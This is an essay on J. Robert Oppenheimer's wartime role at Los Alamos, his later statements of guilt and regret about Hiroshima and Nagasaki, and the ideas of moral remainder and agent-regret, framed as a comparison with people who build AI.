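# Oppenheimer's guilt after the atomic bomb as a model of moral remainder for AI builders

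## Oppenheimer's part in the bomb and why AI builders are compared with him

J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967) was an American theoretical physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico from 1943 to 1945. Scientists there designed and built the first atomic bombs, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two of them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After the war Oppenheimer said that physicists had known sin, confessed to President Harry Truman that he had blood on his hands, and spent years trying to bring nuclear weapons under control.

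AI builders are compared with Oppenheimer because several founders, chief executives and senior scientists of AI companies have said publicly that the systems they are building could be catastrophic, and have kept building them. Some bring up Oppenheimer themselves. Like many of the bomb's makers, some also argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first. But Oppenheimer worked for a government at war, which owned the bomb and decided how to use it, whereas the head of an AI company has a large say in what the company builds and when it is released. The catastrophe people warn of from AI has also not happened so far, unlike the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

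Two terms from moral philosophy often come up in discussions of Oppenheimer's guilt. Moral remainder is what a person still owes, or rightly feels, after a choice, even if it was the best one available. Dirty hands is when someone does a serious wrong because every other option would be worse. Whether either term fits Oppenheimer depends first on what he did and how much of what followed was his to decide.

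### Directing Los Alamos

In the 1930s Oppenheimer taught at Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology, where he trained many of the best American theoretical physicists of the period. In 1942 he took charge of a small group that studied, on paper, how an atomic bomb might work. That autumn the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to make the bomb, began planning a permanent laboratory. Oppenheimer was an unlikely choice to run it because, as Bethe recounts in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1997), he had never directed a large group and was a theorist, while the laboratory would mostly do experiments and engineering. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, overruled these objections and appointed him.

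Hans Bethe, who worked under Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, thought him a marvellous choice to lead the laboratory. He judged that it might have succeeded under somebody else, but with more strain and less speed. Bethe was a friend writing a memorial essay, so he may have been too generous. His view still bears on the question of guilt, because it suggests that Oppenheimer's main effect may have been on when the bomb arrived. Oppenheimer seems to have asked himself something similar. *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Cahn, 1960), the transcript of an interview for the *Saturday Evening Post*, records his memory of a walk in the desert with his brother Frank after the first test, when he may have wondered aloud whether his coming there had made any difference.

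Oppenheimer chose the site with Groves and searched the country for staff. The physicist Victor Weisskopf, whom Bethe quotes, remembered that Oppenheimer contributed ideas only sometimes, and that his influence came from being in the room whenever someone measured a new effect or had a new idea. He also fought Groves's secrecy rules, which were meant to keep each part of the project from knowing much about the others. At Los Alamos, every scientist with a degree could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems. Oppenheimer told Cahn that if each group had received an assignment instead of the whole problem, the laboratory might never have solved the hardest part of the design.

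That part was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. A bomb has to bring its uranium or plutonium together very quickly. Otherwise stray neutrons can start the chain reaction early, and the reaction blows the material apart before much of it has reacted. Firing one piece into another with a gun was simpler and suited uranium, but it was too slow for the plutonium from the project's reactors, which contained an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously. Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory onto implosion, including chemists who had come to purify plutonium and whose original task no longer mattered. The resulting device was so complicated that nobody wanted to rely on it in war without a full test.

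Weisskopf said the scientists built the bomb because they feared that an irresponsible dictator, meaning Hitler, would get one. He added that after Hitler's defeat the danger turned out not to have been so great, but the work went on anyway until the bomb was finished.

### What he advised and what others decided

Oppenheimer had no power to order or forbid an attack, and he did not choose the cities. In the spring of 1945 Groves set up a Target Committee of officers and scientists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), they were looking for an important target in an urban area more than three miles across, which blast could damage effectively and which bombers would probably leave alone until August. Groves wanted an undamaged city so that he could measure the effects accurately. Kyoto and Hiroshima topped the committee's May list.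 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, refused to let Kyoto be bombed, and Nagasaki was added only at the end of July. Oppenheimer gave technical advice. Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) includes his declassified memorandum of 11 May to Groves's deputy on the radiation and the precautions it required.

The question of using the bomb went to a different body, the Interim Committee, which Stimson created in May 1945 with Truman's approval. Its eight civilian members were to advise on atomic energy during and after the war. Stimson chaired it, and James Byrnes represented the President. Four project leaders, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer, formed its Scientific Panel, which met with the committee on 31 May. On 1 June the committee recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war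 plant surrounded by workers' homes. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since women and children lived in those homes.

A group of the project's scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report that rejected a surprise attack and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that military use without warning would make international control of the weapon much harder to achieve. The report went to Stimson on 12 June.

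The panel answered the question of first use four days later in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all four members. They reported that their colleagues disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others wanted the military use best designed to bring about surrender. The panel stood closer to the second group. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work beforehand and inviting suggestions for cooperation. But at the Potsdam conference in July, Truman only hinted to the Soviets that the bomb existed.

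The last paragraph of the panel's report, in which the four members disclaimed any special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised, sits awkwardly with the rest. Whether a demonstration would work is at least partly a technical question, but the panel had also just answered whether an alternative was acceptable, which is not a technical question. Bethe later summarised the exchange as a request for a technically effective alternative and a negative reply, which makes the advice sound narrower than it was.

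A different answer from the panel would probably not have saved Hiroshima. Oppenheimer told Cahn that the use of the bomb "never was our decision, anyway," because the committee had already made its recommendation when it asked the panel for something on paper. His memory for dates was poor. He placed the panel's meetings in July, one of them perhaps in the week before Hiroshima. But the documents support his order of events, since the committee recommended use on 1 June and the panel reported on 16 June. Groves later wrote that the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public that men outside the military had shared in the decision. Compton thought from the beginning that use was a foregone conclusion.

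Oppenheimer was more than a bystander. He sat with the committee on 31 May, the day before it made its recommendation. When the Chicago scientists proposed a demonstration, the panel rejected the idea in a report he signed. The committee agreed with the panel on 21 June and confirmed its earlier advice, according to the US Energy Department's history on the OSTI site.

Truman had the final authority, but historians dispute how far he exercised it. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that the President made a real choice between diplomacy and force, while Robert Norris describes a decision not to override existing plans. On either reading, the order came from the government. *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (Physics Today, 2023) places responsibility for the bombings on the Truman administration and the Army Air Forces, and argues that people who design weapons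 typically have no control over how others use them.

### The test and the two bombings

The test, which Oppenheimer had code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The scientists set off a plutonium device on top of a 100-foot steel tower. They had only a rough idea of its power beforehand; Oppenheimer remembered Bethe's estimate as about 5,000 tons of TNT, which he had thought optimistic. Groves's report to Stimson, published by the State Department, gave a conservative figure of 15,000 to 20,000 tons. Oppenheimer had been anxious not to postpone the test despite bad weather. He wanted the result before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, partly because he thought officials would find it easier to talk to the Russians about the bomb if they were sure it worked.

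At 8:15 on the morning of 6 August, the bomber *Enola Gay* dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It exploded about 600 metres above a hospital, according to the City of Hiroshima. Three days later, a plutonium bomb of the Trinity type destroyed much of Nagasaki. *Nagasaki* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) explains that the crew attacked the city mainly because visibility was poor over the day's primary target. Burr gives the yields as roughly 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT. A third plutonium core was on its way to the Pacific when Japan indicated that it would surrender. Oppenheimer took a general order to stop shipping munitions to include the core and recalled it. He then telephoned Groves to say he hoped he had read the order correctly.

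Nobody knows how many people the two bombs killed. *How Many Were killed?* takes one of the lower estimates from a 1967 United Nations report. This Japanese estimate, made about six months after the attacks, was 78,000 dead in Hiroshima and 27,000 in Nagasaki, with the missing counted separately. The City of Hiroshima estimates that 140,000 people had died there by the end of 1945, give or take 10,000. For Nagasaki, the Bulletin gives 45,000 to 75,000 dead in the immediate aftermath. For both cities together, the low figures add up to about 105,000 and the high ones to about 225,000.

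The estimates differ partly because they end at different dates. Radiation and injuries kept killing people for months, and the city ends its estimate in December 1945 because the acute effects of radiation had largely subsided by then. When deaths up to 1950 are included, the total for Hiroshima alone exceeds 200,000, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why don't we know the exact death toll from the bombing?* (2018).

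The method of counting affects the death toll just as much. The prefectural police used examinations of bodies and cremation approvals, and by the end of August 1945 had counted 66,000 dead and 10,000 missing, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. A later name-by-name search by the city confirmed that 88,978 people had died by the end of 1945, as Tanaka reports in *Investigation by City of Hiroshima puts A-bomb death toll...*. Counts like these are minimums because they miss anyone who left neither an identifiable body nor a relative to report the death. Officials reached the figure of more than 200,000 in 1953 by subtracting about 158,000 known survivors from a population of about 420,000 and adjusting the result for other data.

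Hiroshima's population on the day of the bombing is uncertain. The city now puts it at about 350,000, including soldiers, people from nearby towns who had come to demolish buildings, and conscripted labourers from Korea and elsewhere in Japan's empire. According to UCLA's *Children of the Atomic Bomb*, the chaos after the explosions made an orderly count impossible. The city's estimate of 140,000 deaths is probably the best single figure for Hiroshima, but it covers only the first five months.

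### Oppenheimer's later posts

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, the Scientific Panel sent Stimson its views on the future of atomic weapons, in Compton, Lawrence and colleagues' *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945). Oppenheimer then remained a government adviser for most of the next nine years. The main dates, nearly all from Bethe, are these:

- **1946:** member of the committee under David Lilienthal that drew up a plan for international control of atomic energy.
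- **1946–1952:** chairman of the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work.
- **1947–1952:** adviser to the armed forces' Joint Research and Development Board, where he chaired the Committee on Atomic Energy.
- **1951–1954:** member of the Science Advisory Committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization.
- **1952–1953:** member of the Secretary of State's panel on disarmament.
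- **December 1953:** President Eisenhower ordered an end to his clearance for secret work.
- **1954:** after a security hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4 to 1 to withhold the clearance.
- **18 February 1967:** died in Princeton, New Jersey.
- **2022:** the government reversed the 1954 decision after finding the investigation flawed and unlawful, as Blakemore notes in *Who is Oppenheimer?* (2023).

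## What Oppenheimer admitted and what he declined to regret

Oppenheimer's best-known statement about guilt comes from a November 1947 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he said that physicists had "known sin". He did not say in the lecture that he was wrong to build the bomb, although people often take the line as that confession. He also declined to say so when interviewers later gave him the chance, but he said repeatedly that his part in the bombings troubled him.

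### The 1947 lecture

The wording of the lecture is certain. MIT's *Technology Review* printed the lecture in February 1948, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted it the next month as Oppenheimer's *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948). According to Today in Science History, he gave it on 25 November 1947, and it also appears in his 1955 book *The Open Mind*.

Most of the lecture is about other things, such as how fast physics was recovering from the war, what physicists were learning about elementary particles, and whether other people might benefit from scientists' habits of work. Oppenheimer also told jokes, including one about a young physicist applying for war work who had to state whether he drank never, occasionally, habitually or to excess. The physicist ticked both "occasionally" and "to excess", and Oppenheimer thought Americans took their wars the same way.

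Oppenheimer introduced the subject of the bomb by describing a "legacy of concern" that the war had left among scientists. He thought they were unlikely to be rid of it altogether, and that perhaps they should not be. He said the concern was most acute, and had been "more prolix" than anywhere else, among people who had worked on atomic weapons. This was a dry remark about how much they had all talked, presumably including himself. Steven Shapin, writing in the London Review of Books, judges that Oppenheimer agonised in public more than anyone else.

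Oppenheimer then said that most historians would probably agree that other inventions, notably radar, had done more to decide the war. Yet he doubted that work on radar alone would have caused such moral trouble. He thought the bomb was different because its physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". Physicists felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for suggesting the weapon, supporting it and in large measure achieving it. They also could not forget that the country's use of the weapons had shown the inhumanity and evil of modern war.

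Oppenheimer's famous sentence comes next: "In some sort of crude sense which no vulgarity, no humor ..."

With the hedge at the start, Oppenheimer was probably apologising for the word "sin", which was an odd one to use before engineers and scientists. The hedge could also mean that the guilt was slight, but that is less likely because he says in the rest of the clause that neither joking about the feeling nor exaggerating it will make it go away.

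Oppenheimer's use of "the physicists" rather than "I" is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the sentence as a personal confession. "The physicists" includes people who never worked on the bomb and people who worked on it and felt no guilt. He also said that they had "known" sin, which is vaguer than saying they had sinned. People usually come to know sin by committing it, but the phrase doesn't specify which act was sinful.

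Oppenheimer admitted that physicists had proposed the weapon and largely made it, that its use had displayed the evil of modern war in general, and that the word "sin" applied to some part of this. But he did not admit that physicists should have refused to build it or that the government should not have dropped it. He did not name Hiroshima or Nagasaki in this passage.

A little further on, he discussed the idea that scientists should take responsibility for the fruits of their work. He said he would not argue against it, but that such responsibility had been very ineffective and necessarily would remain so. He thought it amounted to little more than telling the man of learning to be "properly uncomfortable", and at worst gave scientists an excuse to meddle in matters they knew nothing about. A scientist's true responsibility, he said, was to the integrity and vigour of his science and to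 teaching what he had found. This was a strange position for the man who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee. It also means he attached no particular duty to the guilt he had just described.

Many readers first encountered the lecture through Time magazine, which reported that Oppenheimer had "frankly admitted" science's sense of guilt and printed the famous sentence in full. Its excerpt left out the joke about prolixity, the remark about radar, and his most specific admission, that physicists felt responsible for suggesting, supporting and achieving the weapon.

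### Colleagues who rejected the word

Some veterans of Los Alamos were furious. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had not worked on the bomb but knew many who had, described their reaction in the documentary *The Day after Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). They said Oppenheimer had "no right to weep in public for us". They thought they had done honest technical work to win the war and were no guiltier than anyone else who made weapons for it.

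They complained that Oppenheimer confessed on behalf of people who had not asked him to, which seems fair, since his subject was "the physicists." They also argued that making an atomic bomb was no worse than making other weapons, and Oppenheimer says little in the lecture to answer this. His point about laboratories and journals explains why physicists felt closer to the bomb than to radar, but it does not show that they were more to blame for it than an engineer was for an ordinary bomber.

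Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard, objected on different grounds. "Scientists aren't responsible for the facts that are in nature," he said, according to Longreads' *A Profile of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). He argued that their job was to find the facts and that there was no sin in doing so. The *Bulletin* printed an article by Bridgman on scientists and social responsibility directly after Oppenheimer's lecture.

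Bridgman's defence works for the discovery of fission, a fact about nature, but much less well for Los Alamos, where people designed and built a device. Oppenheimer had already made this distinction in 1945, when he said that the wartime work had involved little fundamental discovery and that the bomb was not "a new discovery of reality". If the scientists at Los Alamos were innocent, it was because they had good reasons to make the weapon, as the angry veterans said.

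### Killing, pride or pleasure

Oppenheimer did not say which sin he meant, and people have suggested several, the most obvious being the killing. The sentence before his remark about sin is about the weapons "as they were in fact used", and an audience in 1947 would have thought at once of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The veterans who protested that they were no guiltier than other weapon-makers seem to have understood him this way too.

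Oppenheimer rejected this reading in a 1965 television interview with CBS. In VoiceTube's captions of the interview, he recalls his old remark and says he "didn't mean by that the deaths" that had resulted from the work. He said he had meant the sin of pride. The scientists had turned to changing the course of history, and "had the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man". He said this was not the natural business of a scientist. The captions are computer-generated, but CBS News' *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview* also quotes him on the "sin of pride".

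Oppenheimer's own explanation deserves weight, but he gave it almost eighteen years later, and it is more comfortable than the alternative because it moves the fault from the deaths of over 100,000 people to an attitude the scientists had taken. In a speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he had himself warned that what people say about their motives may not be adequate.

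Still, there is earlier evidence for pride. In the 1947 lecture he attacked scientists who intruded into fields they did not understand, and said studying physics "does not make philosopher-kings". In Japan in 1960 he cited the stories of Adam and Prometheus as warnings about "going beyond the familiar compass of human life", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's visit to Japan* (2023).

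He had also described a belief at Los Alamos that looks very much like the pride he later condemned. In a statement that Longreads quotes, he said the scientists thought that if atomic weapons were possible, they must be made "for the world to see", as the best argument science could offer for a more reasonable relationship between nations. Scientists who build a weapon because they think seeing it will improve mankind's behaviour are claiming to know a good deal about what is good for man.

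Dyson is most often credited with the idea that the sin lay in enjoying the work. The scientists' enjoyment is well established. In Nassau Weekly's *Tim Nunan and Freeman Dyson*, Dyson agreed that the Los Alamos veterans he met at Cornell were exuberant and had a lot of fun building the bomb. Bethe, in a passage quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), thought that Los Alamos veterans looked back on their time there as "the great time of their lives" in a way that nobody from the other wartime laboratories quite did. Blakemore recounts that a crowd of scientists at Los Alamos cheered Oppenheimer on the night of the Hiroshima bombing.

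Taking pleasure in a hard technical problem is not usually a sin, but it becomes troubling if it keeps people from asking whether they should go on. Dyson thought something like this had happened to Oppenheimer, who in his view drove Los Alamos to its goal "without pause for rest or reflection". Dyson said in the documentary that he had felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons himself. He also spoke of a "technical arrogance" that overcomes people when they see what they can do with their minds, and at that point pleasure is hard to separate from pride.

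Pride is probably the best account of what Oppenheimer came to mean, and it fits the second half of his lecture. But the passage itself is about weapons and how people had used them, and he must have known listeners would think of the dead. The pleasure reading is more useful for understanding Los Alamos than for understanding his sentence, since he did not mention enjoyment when he explained it.

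### The Philadelphia address of 1945

Oppenheimer had been blunter two years before the MIT lecture, when he spoke to the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia on 16 November 1945. The society published the text as *Atomic Weapons* (1946), and, as with the lecture, there is no reason to doubt the wording. A few weeks before the speech, he had told President Truman that he had blood on his hands.

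Oppenheimer said "We have made a thing" that by all the standards of the world they had grown up in "is an evil thing". In this speech he called the weapon itself evil, and by "we" he clearly meant its makers. He also admitted that before the New Mexico test some of them had told each other that atomic weapons were not so very bad. They had written down square miles and tonnages and looked at pictures of bombed Europe, but after the test they stopped saying it. He reminded his audience of photographs of burned people, and said that the Nagasaki bomb would have destroyed ten square miles if there had been ten square miles to destroy.

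But he did not conclude that the scientists should not have made the bomb. He said that making it had again raised the question of whether it is good to learn about the world and gain power over it, and that scientists had to answer with "an unalterable yes". He opened by saying that it would have been a pleasure to share the scientists' pride in the physics behind the weapon, if secrecy had allowed it. He was also confident about the future in a way that now looks reckless, telling his audience that "in a world of atomic weapons wars will cease".

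In the speech, Oppenheimer said that atomic weapons were weapons of aggression, surprise and terror, and that future strategy might differ from their use against "an essentially defeated enemy". He was describing Japan, only three months after it surrendered, and the phrase is hard to reconcile with his later defence of the bombings. It does not prove that he thought them unnecessary, since a defeated country can still refuse to surrender, but it shows that his doubts about the military need for them did not begin in old age.

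### What he told Robert Cahn in 1960

The journalist Robert Cahn interviewed Oppenheimer in February 1960, but his article on the Trinity test used little of the conversation. For decades researchers could read the transcript only with the family's permission, until the American Institute of Physics (AIP) opened it to everyone in April 2026.

The transcript is good evidence of what Oppenheimer thought but weaker evidence of his exact words. No recording is known to survive. According to AIP's *Robert Oppenheimer on the Manhattan Project*, his answers are reasonably complete but not always correctly transcribed, and the questions are not verbatim. AIP (2026) describes the transcript as a near-verbatim summary. The typist wrote "Argina" for Arjuna, the prince in the Hindu scripture the Bhagavad Gita. AIP's *Robert Oppenheimer Oral Histories* warns readers not to rely on such interviews for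 facts, which is sensible given how badly Oppenheimer remembered dates.

He told Cahn that about an hour after the test, once the reports on its power had come in, he walked into the desert near the base camp. He found a turtle about a foot wide on its back, probably knocked over by the blast, and turned it right side up. "It just seemed we had done enough harm for one night," he said. The story suggests that he already thought of the bomb in terms of harm three weeks before it killed anyone in Japan, but he was recalling it fifteen years later and nobody else was there to confirm it.

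His account of that morning also bears on the question of pride. He said that the war with Japan was not in his mind, and that he was, "perhaps quite wrongly, thinking beyond that", to a world with no more wars. He had not exactly wanted atomic bombs to be possible. He said it would have been all right if the test had failed in a way that proved nobody could ever make one. He dreaded a failure caused by the laboratory's own blunders, which would have misled the government about a weapon that was in fact possible.

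In an answer about the advice the scientists had given, Oppenheimer said the decision to use the bomb was never their own. He said they had been "prisoners of the view" that Japan would not surrender without an invasion or something like it. He learned only much later that the Japanese had tried to negotiate through the Soviet government, and that their cabinet had been delicately balanced between a war party and a peace party.

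Cahn then asked what Oppenheimer might have suggested had he known. Oppenheimer replied that he would at least have wanted a much more explicit warning and tried to reduce the loss of life. He thought he would also have "tried to get a negotiated peace without the use of the bomb". He imagined a demonstration over an industrial area that the Americans had arranged to have emptied, because the Trinity test had left little to see except that the tower was gone. It had occurred to him after the test, though not vividly, that the light alone might impress an enemy who was ready to be impressed.

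This surprised even people who knew his life well. Daniel (2026), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer Oral Histories Still Spark Discussion to This Day*, reports that Kai Bird, who co-wrote the biography *American Prometheus*, asked at AIP's launch event what Oppenheimer could have seen by 1960 to make him say such a thing. Bird had not used the interview for his book. Oppenheimer's remarks in the transcript about the Japanese approach to Moscow partly answer the question. He also mentioned Stimson's diary and a book that the historian Feis was then writing, so he was evidently following new work on the end of the war.

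All of that depends on knowledge he did not have in 1945, and he added that his newer view of the Japanese government might be wrong too. But even given what people believed at the time, he said, the Allies should have warned of more than further bombardment in the Potsdam declaration, their July 1945 call for Japan's surrender. The Japanese had already lived through bombardment and could not have understood that something new was coming. The warning was so vague that nobody evacuated the target cities. At Hiroshima, he said, an all-clear sounded just before the explosion.

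He put this impersonally, as a fault in "the warning". He did not mention here that he had sat with the Interim Committee the day before it recommended an attack without warning, or that his panel had not asked for a warning in its report two weeks later.

### Tokyo and Osaka, September 1960

Seven months later Oppenheimer made his only trip to Japan. The Japan Committee for Intellectual Interchange, which had invited him to lecture, kept Hiroshima and Nagasaki off his itinerary and asked him to talk about recent physics and policy.

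At a press conference in Tokyo on 5 September, a reporter asked Oppenheimer how he felt about coming to Japan as a man responsible for the bombs. According to Japan Today, he replied that he did not think coming had changed his "sense of anguish about my part in this whole piece of history". Nor had it "fully made me regret my responsibility for the technical success of the enterprise". He then tried to put it more simply, saying that he did feel bad but did not "feel worse tonight than last night".

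A room full of journalists heard this reply, which is strong evidence that he said something very close to it. However, the version in *Japan Today* comes from a 2019 historical article, and some of the meaning depends on single words. If "fully" is accurate, he was leaving room for partial regret. He declined to regret the "technical success", which concerns making the bomb rather than using it. Unlike the MIT lecture, the reply was about himself, and he spoke of "my part" and "my responsibility".

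Twelve days later, after a lecture in Osaka, a 21-year-old American named Ted Reynolds, whose family lived in Hiroshima and campaigned against nuclear tests, handed Oppenheimer a letter. In it, the family invited him to the city and said that people there bore no animosity towards any individual. Oppenheimer declined, citing his hosts' advice, and never went to Hiroshima, but he kept the letter for the rest of his life. A local newspaper, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported him as saying that if the choice had been his he would have "wished to have quietly visited the city". His hosts were paying him well and did not want a scene. Still, he could have pressed them harder, or come back later as a private visitor.

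### The private apology of 1964

The most emotional report of Oppenheimer's remorse concerns a meeting on 5 June 1964 with hibakusha, survivors of the two atomic bombings. About forty people, twenty-five of them survivors, were touring eight countries on a peace pilgrimage proposed by the activist Barbara Reynolds. The group included Naomi Shono, a physicist from Hiroshima who had been eager to meet Oppenheimer.

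In 2015, the World Friendship Center in Hiroshima filmed participants' memories for its fiftieth anniversary, and the group's interpreter, Yoko Teichler, described the meeting. *Oppenheimer tearfully apologized to Hiroshima atomic bomb survivors* (Morita, 2024) reports her saying that tears streamed down Oppenheimer's cheeks and he apologised profusely. *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* (Yamashita) quotes her as saying that he told them "again and again how sorry he was". The center stored the footage without using it, and newspapers did not report it until June 2024, five years after Teichler's death.

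The meeting almost certainly took place. A copy of a letter asking Oppenheimer to see Shono survives, and Shono wrote on his itinerary for 5 June that he had a private meeting with him. Teichler is the only source for the apology, and she was speaking fifty-one years later at an anniversary celebration. She was well placed to know what Oppenheimer said because she had to translate it, but accounts of her testimony differ on who was present. Morita describes a meeting with Shono, while The Japan Times reports two hibakusha. The newspaper also notes that there is no record of Oppenheimer formally apologising for the bombing.

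Oppenheimer probably wept and said he was sorry. It is less clear what he meant, because "sorry" can express sympathy for someone's suffering or remorse for having caused it. The reports of Teichler's account do not say whether Oppenheimer told the visitors he had been wrong. His grandson Charles said at the 2026 launch that Oppenheimer "did not apologize" for making the weapon, which appears to be true of his public statements.

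Former president Truman had met the same pilgrims a month before. According to Yamashita, he talked with them for five minutes, told them that the bombings had been necessary and did not apologize. Hiromu Morishita, a teacher whose face still bore scars from Hiroshima, asked in his notebook that night whether Truman had not thought of all the young lives.

### The 1965 interview and the missing "no regrets"

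Writers sometimes claim that Oppenheimer said near the end of his life that he did not regret his part in the bomb. BBVA OpenMind's *Oppenheimer From the Atomic Bomb to Pacifism* goes further and says he affirmed that he would have done everything exactly the same. The evidence for this is poor. The obvious place to look is the 1965 CBS interview, but neither CBS's account nor the captions contain such a sentence.

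Oppenheimer was more hesitant when asked whether the bombing had been necessary. He replied that General George Marshall, the wartime army chief, and Stimson had believed, in good faith and on the best evidence they had, that the alternative was an invasion with slaughter on a massive scale. He thought the bomb was an enormous relief compared with an invasion. He called ending the war in this way "certainly cruel", but he was not "confident that a better course was then open". He then admitted that he did not have a very good answer.

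The interviewer suggested that Oppenheimer and others still suffered from a bad conscience. Oppenheimer would not speak for the others, though he had done so in 1947. He said that when you play a meaningful part in causing over 100,000 deaths, you naturally do not think of it with ease. He believed he and the others had "a great cause to do this", but he did not think their consciences should be entirely easy about going from studying nature to changing the course of history.

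His 1965 statement sounds firmer than the 1960 Cahn interview, where he said that with better information he would have tried for a negotiated peace. The two statements are compatible, but only barely. He never claimed in 1960 that the attempt would have worked, and in 1965 he said that he could not be sure of a better course. The setting may also have mattered, since he was speaking on national television in 1965, whereas Cahn was gathering background for a magazine story about the test. The 1960 transcript probably comes closer to his doubts, though the 1965 film is the better record of his words.

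### Whether anguish without regret makes sense

Roughly speaking, Oppenheimer in these years felt anguish about his part in the bombings but did not, or did not fully, regret having made the bomb. This sounds evasive to some people, who think that if he was right to build it, he had no reason for anguish, and if his anguish was justified, he should have wished he had refused.

The objection conflates two things that people call regret, wishing that something had not happened and thinking that one should have acted differently. Suppose a ship's captain orders a flooding compartment sealed with sailors still inside, because otherwise the ship will sink with everyone aboard. He may grieve for those men all his life, as the one who gave the order, in a way that a passenger would not. He may also be sure, without contradiction, that he would give the order again. Bernard Williams's term "agent-regret",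 for what people feel at having caused a harm whether or not they were at fault, describes at least part of his grief.

So the captain can coherently feel anguish without regret, but only if he believes that every other option he had was worse. If he later learns that there was time to get the men out, he should feel regret as well as grief.

Oppenheimer met the condition best for the decision to start work on the bomb, when the scientists feared that Hitler would get one. He met it less clearly for finishing the work after Germany's surrender. By his own account, he was thinking at Trinity of a world without war, and in 1965 he called it a sin for the scientists to have thought they knew what was good for man. If that account is right, he came to condemn one of his main reasons for wanting the test to succeed. He could still think the work was justified, because people sometimes do the right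 thing partly for a bad reason. But he would then need another reason good enough to justify it, and the one he offered in 1965 was that the bomb had spared both sides an invasion.

Oppenheimer's position is weakest on the advice he gave. He told Cahn that the warning to Japan was inadequate even by what people knew in 1945, which implies that someone should have acted differently. He was one of the few scientists in a position to press for a better warning, so he had grounds for regret in the stricter sense, but he never quite expressed that regret as his own.

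His brother Frank, who also worked on the bomb, was more willing to judge joining the project separately from continuing it and using the bomb. In *The Day after Trinity* he said he could not feel that he should have stayed out, because the worry about fascism had been valid and there had been almost no way of stopping the bomb. But he thought it would have been good to stop a little sooner, perhaps after Germany's defeat, and certainly never to have used the bomb on a city.

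## The Truman meeting and the builder's share of responsibility

On 25 October 1945, eleven weeks after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer told President Truman in the Oval Office that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later claimed to have replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it. By this reasoning, the person who orders the use of a weapon is responsible for the deaths, rather than the person who built it. If Truman was right, much of Oppenheimer's anguish was misplaced.

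### What happened on 25 October 1945

Truman did not record his conversations in the Oval Office, so nobody knows exactly what he and Oppenheimer said. The historian Bill Black compares the surviving accounts in Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands*. Oppenheimer had come to argue for international regulation of atomic energy because he feared an arms race with the Soviet Union. Truman asked when the Soviets would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman answered "Never," though the Soviets had one by 1949.

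The earliest account of what followed is a memo that Truman sent on 7 May 1946 to Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State. Oppenheimer had just written to Truman criticising the planned atomic tests at Bikini, and Truman passed the letter on as the work of a "cry baby" scientist. He recalled that Oppenheimer had visited him some months earlier, wrung his hands for most of the meeting, and said there was blood on them "because of the discovery of atomic energy". Truman did not mention in the memo how he had replied.

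Truman's reply first appears in the journal of David Lilienthal, who by the end of 1946 chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission. On 11 December Truman told the commissioners about a scientist who had sat wringing his hands, and he acted out the gesture. The scientist had said "I have blood on my hands" because he had helped to make the bomb. Truman claimed to have told him that the blood was on Truman's hands and "to let me worry about that". Lilienthal wrote this down when he got home, and noted that Truman had told him the story before.

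These two accounts are the best evidence, but both come from Truman, who was already telling the story at Oppenheimer's expense. They give good reason to believe that Oppenheimer said something about blood on hands, but weaker reason to believe that Truman answered as he claimed, since people often improve their own lines when retelling a story.

Biographers published gentler versions in the 1960s. Nuel Pharr Davis, who had interviewed Oppenheimer, wrote in *Lawrence and Oppenheimer* (1968) that Truman asked what was the matter, Oppenheimer mumbled "I feel we have blood on our hands", and Truman replied "Never mind. It'll all come out in the wash." His account may be close to Oppenheimer's own memory of the meeting, but Davis gave no footnotes, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books later thought that critics had greatly overrated the book.

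Peter Michelmore, who interviewed Oppenheimer's widow and brother for a 1969 biography, added that Truman held out his handkerchief and asked whether Oppenheimer would like to wipe his hands. The historian Paul Boyer told a similar story in 1985, which he got from Ralph Lapp, a Manhattan Project physicist who was not at the meeting. The handkerchief is doubtful because Truman did not mention it in the memo or to the commissioners, even though it would have suited his mockery of Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer's biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin suggest that Truman made it up as he embellished the story.

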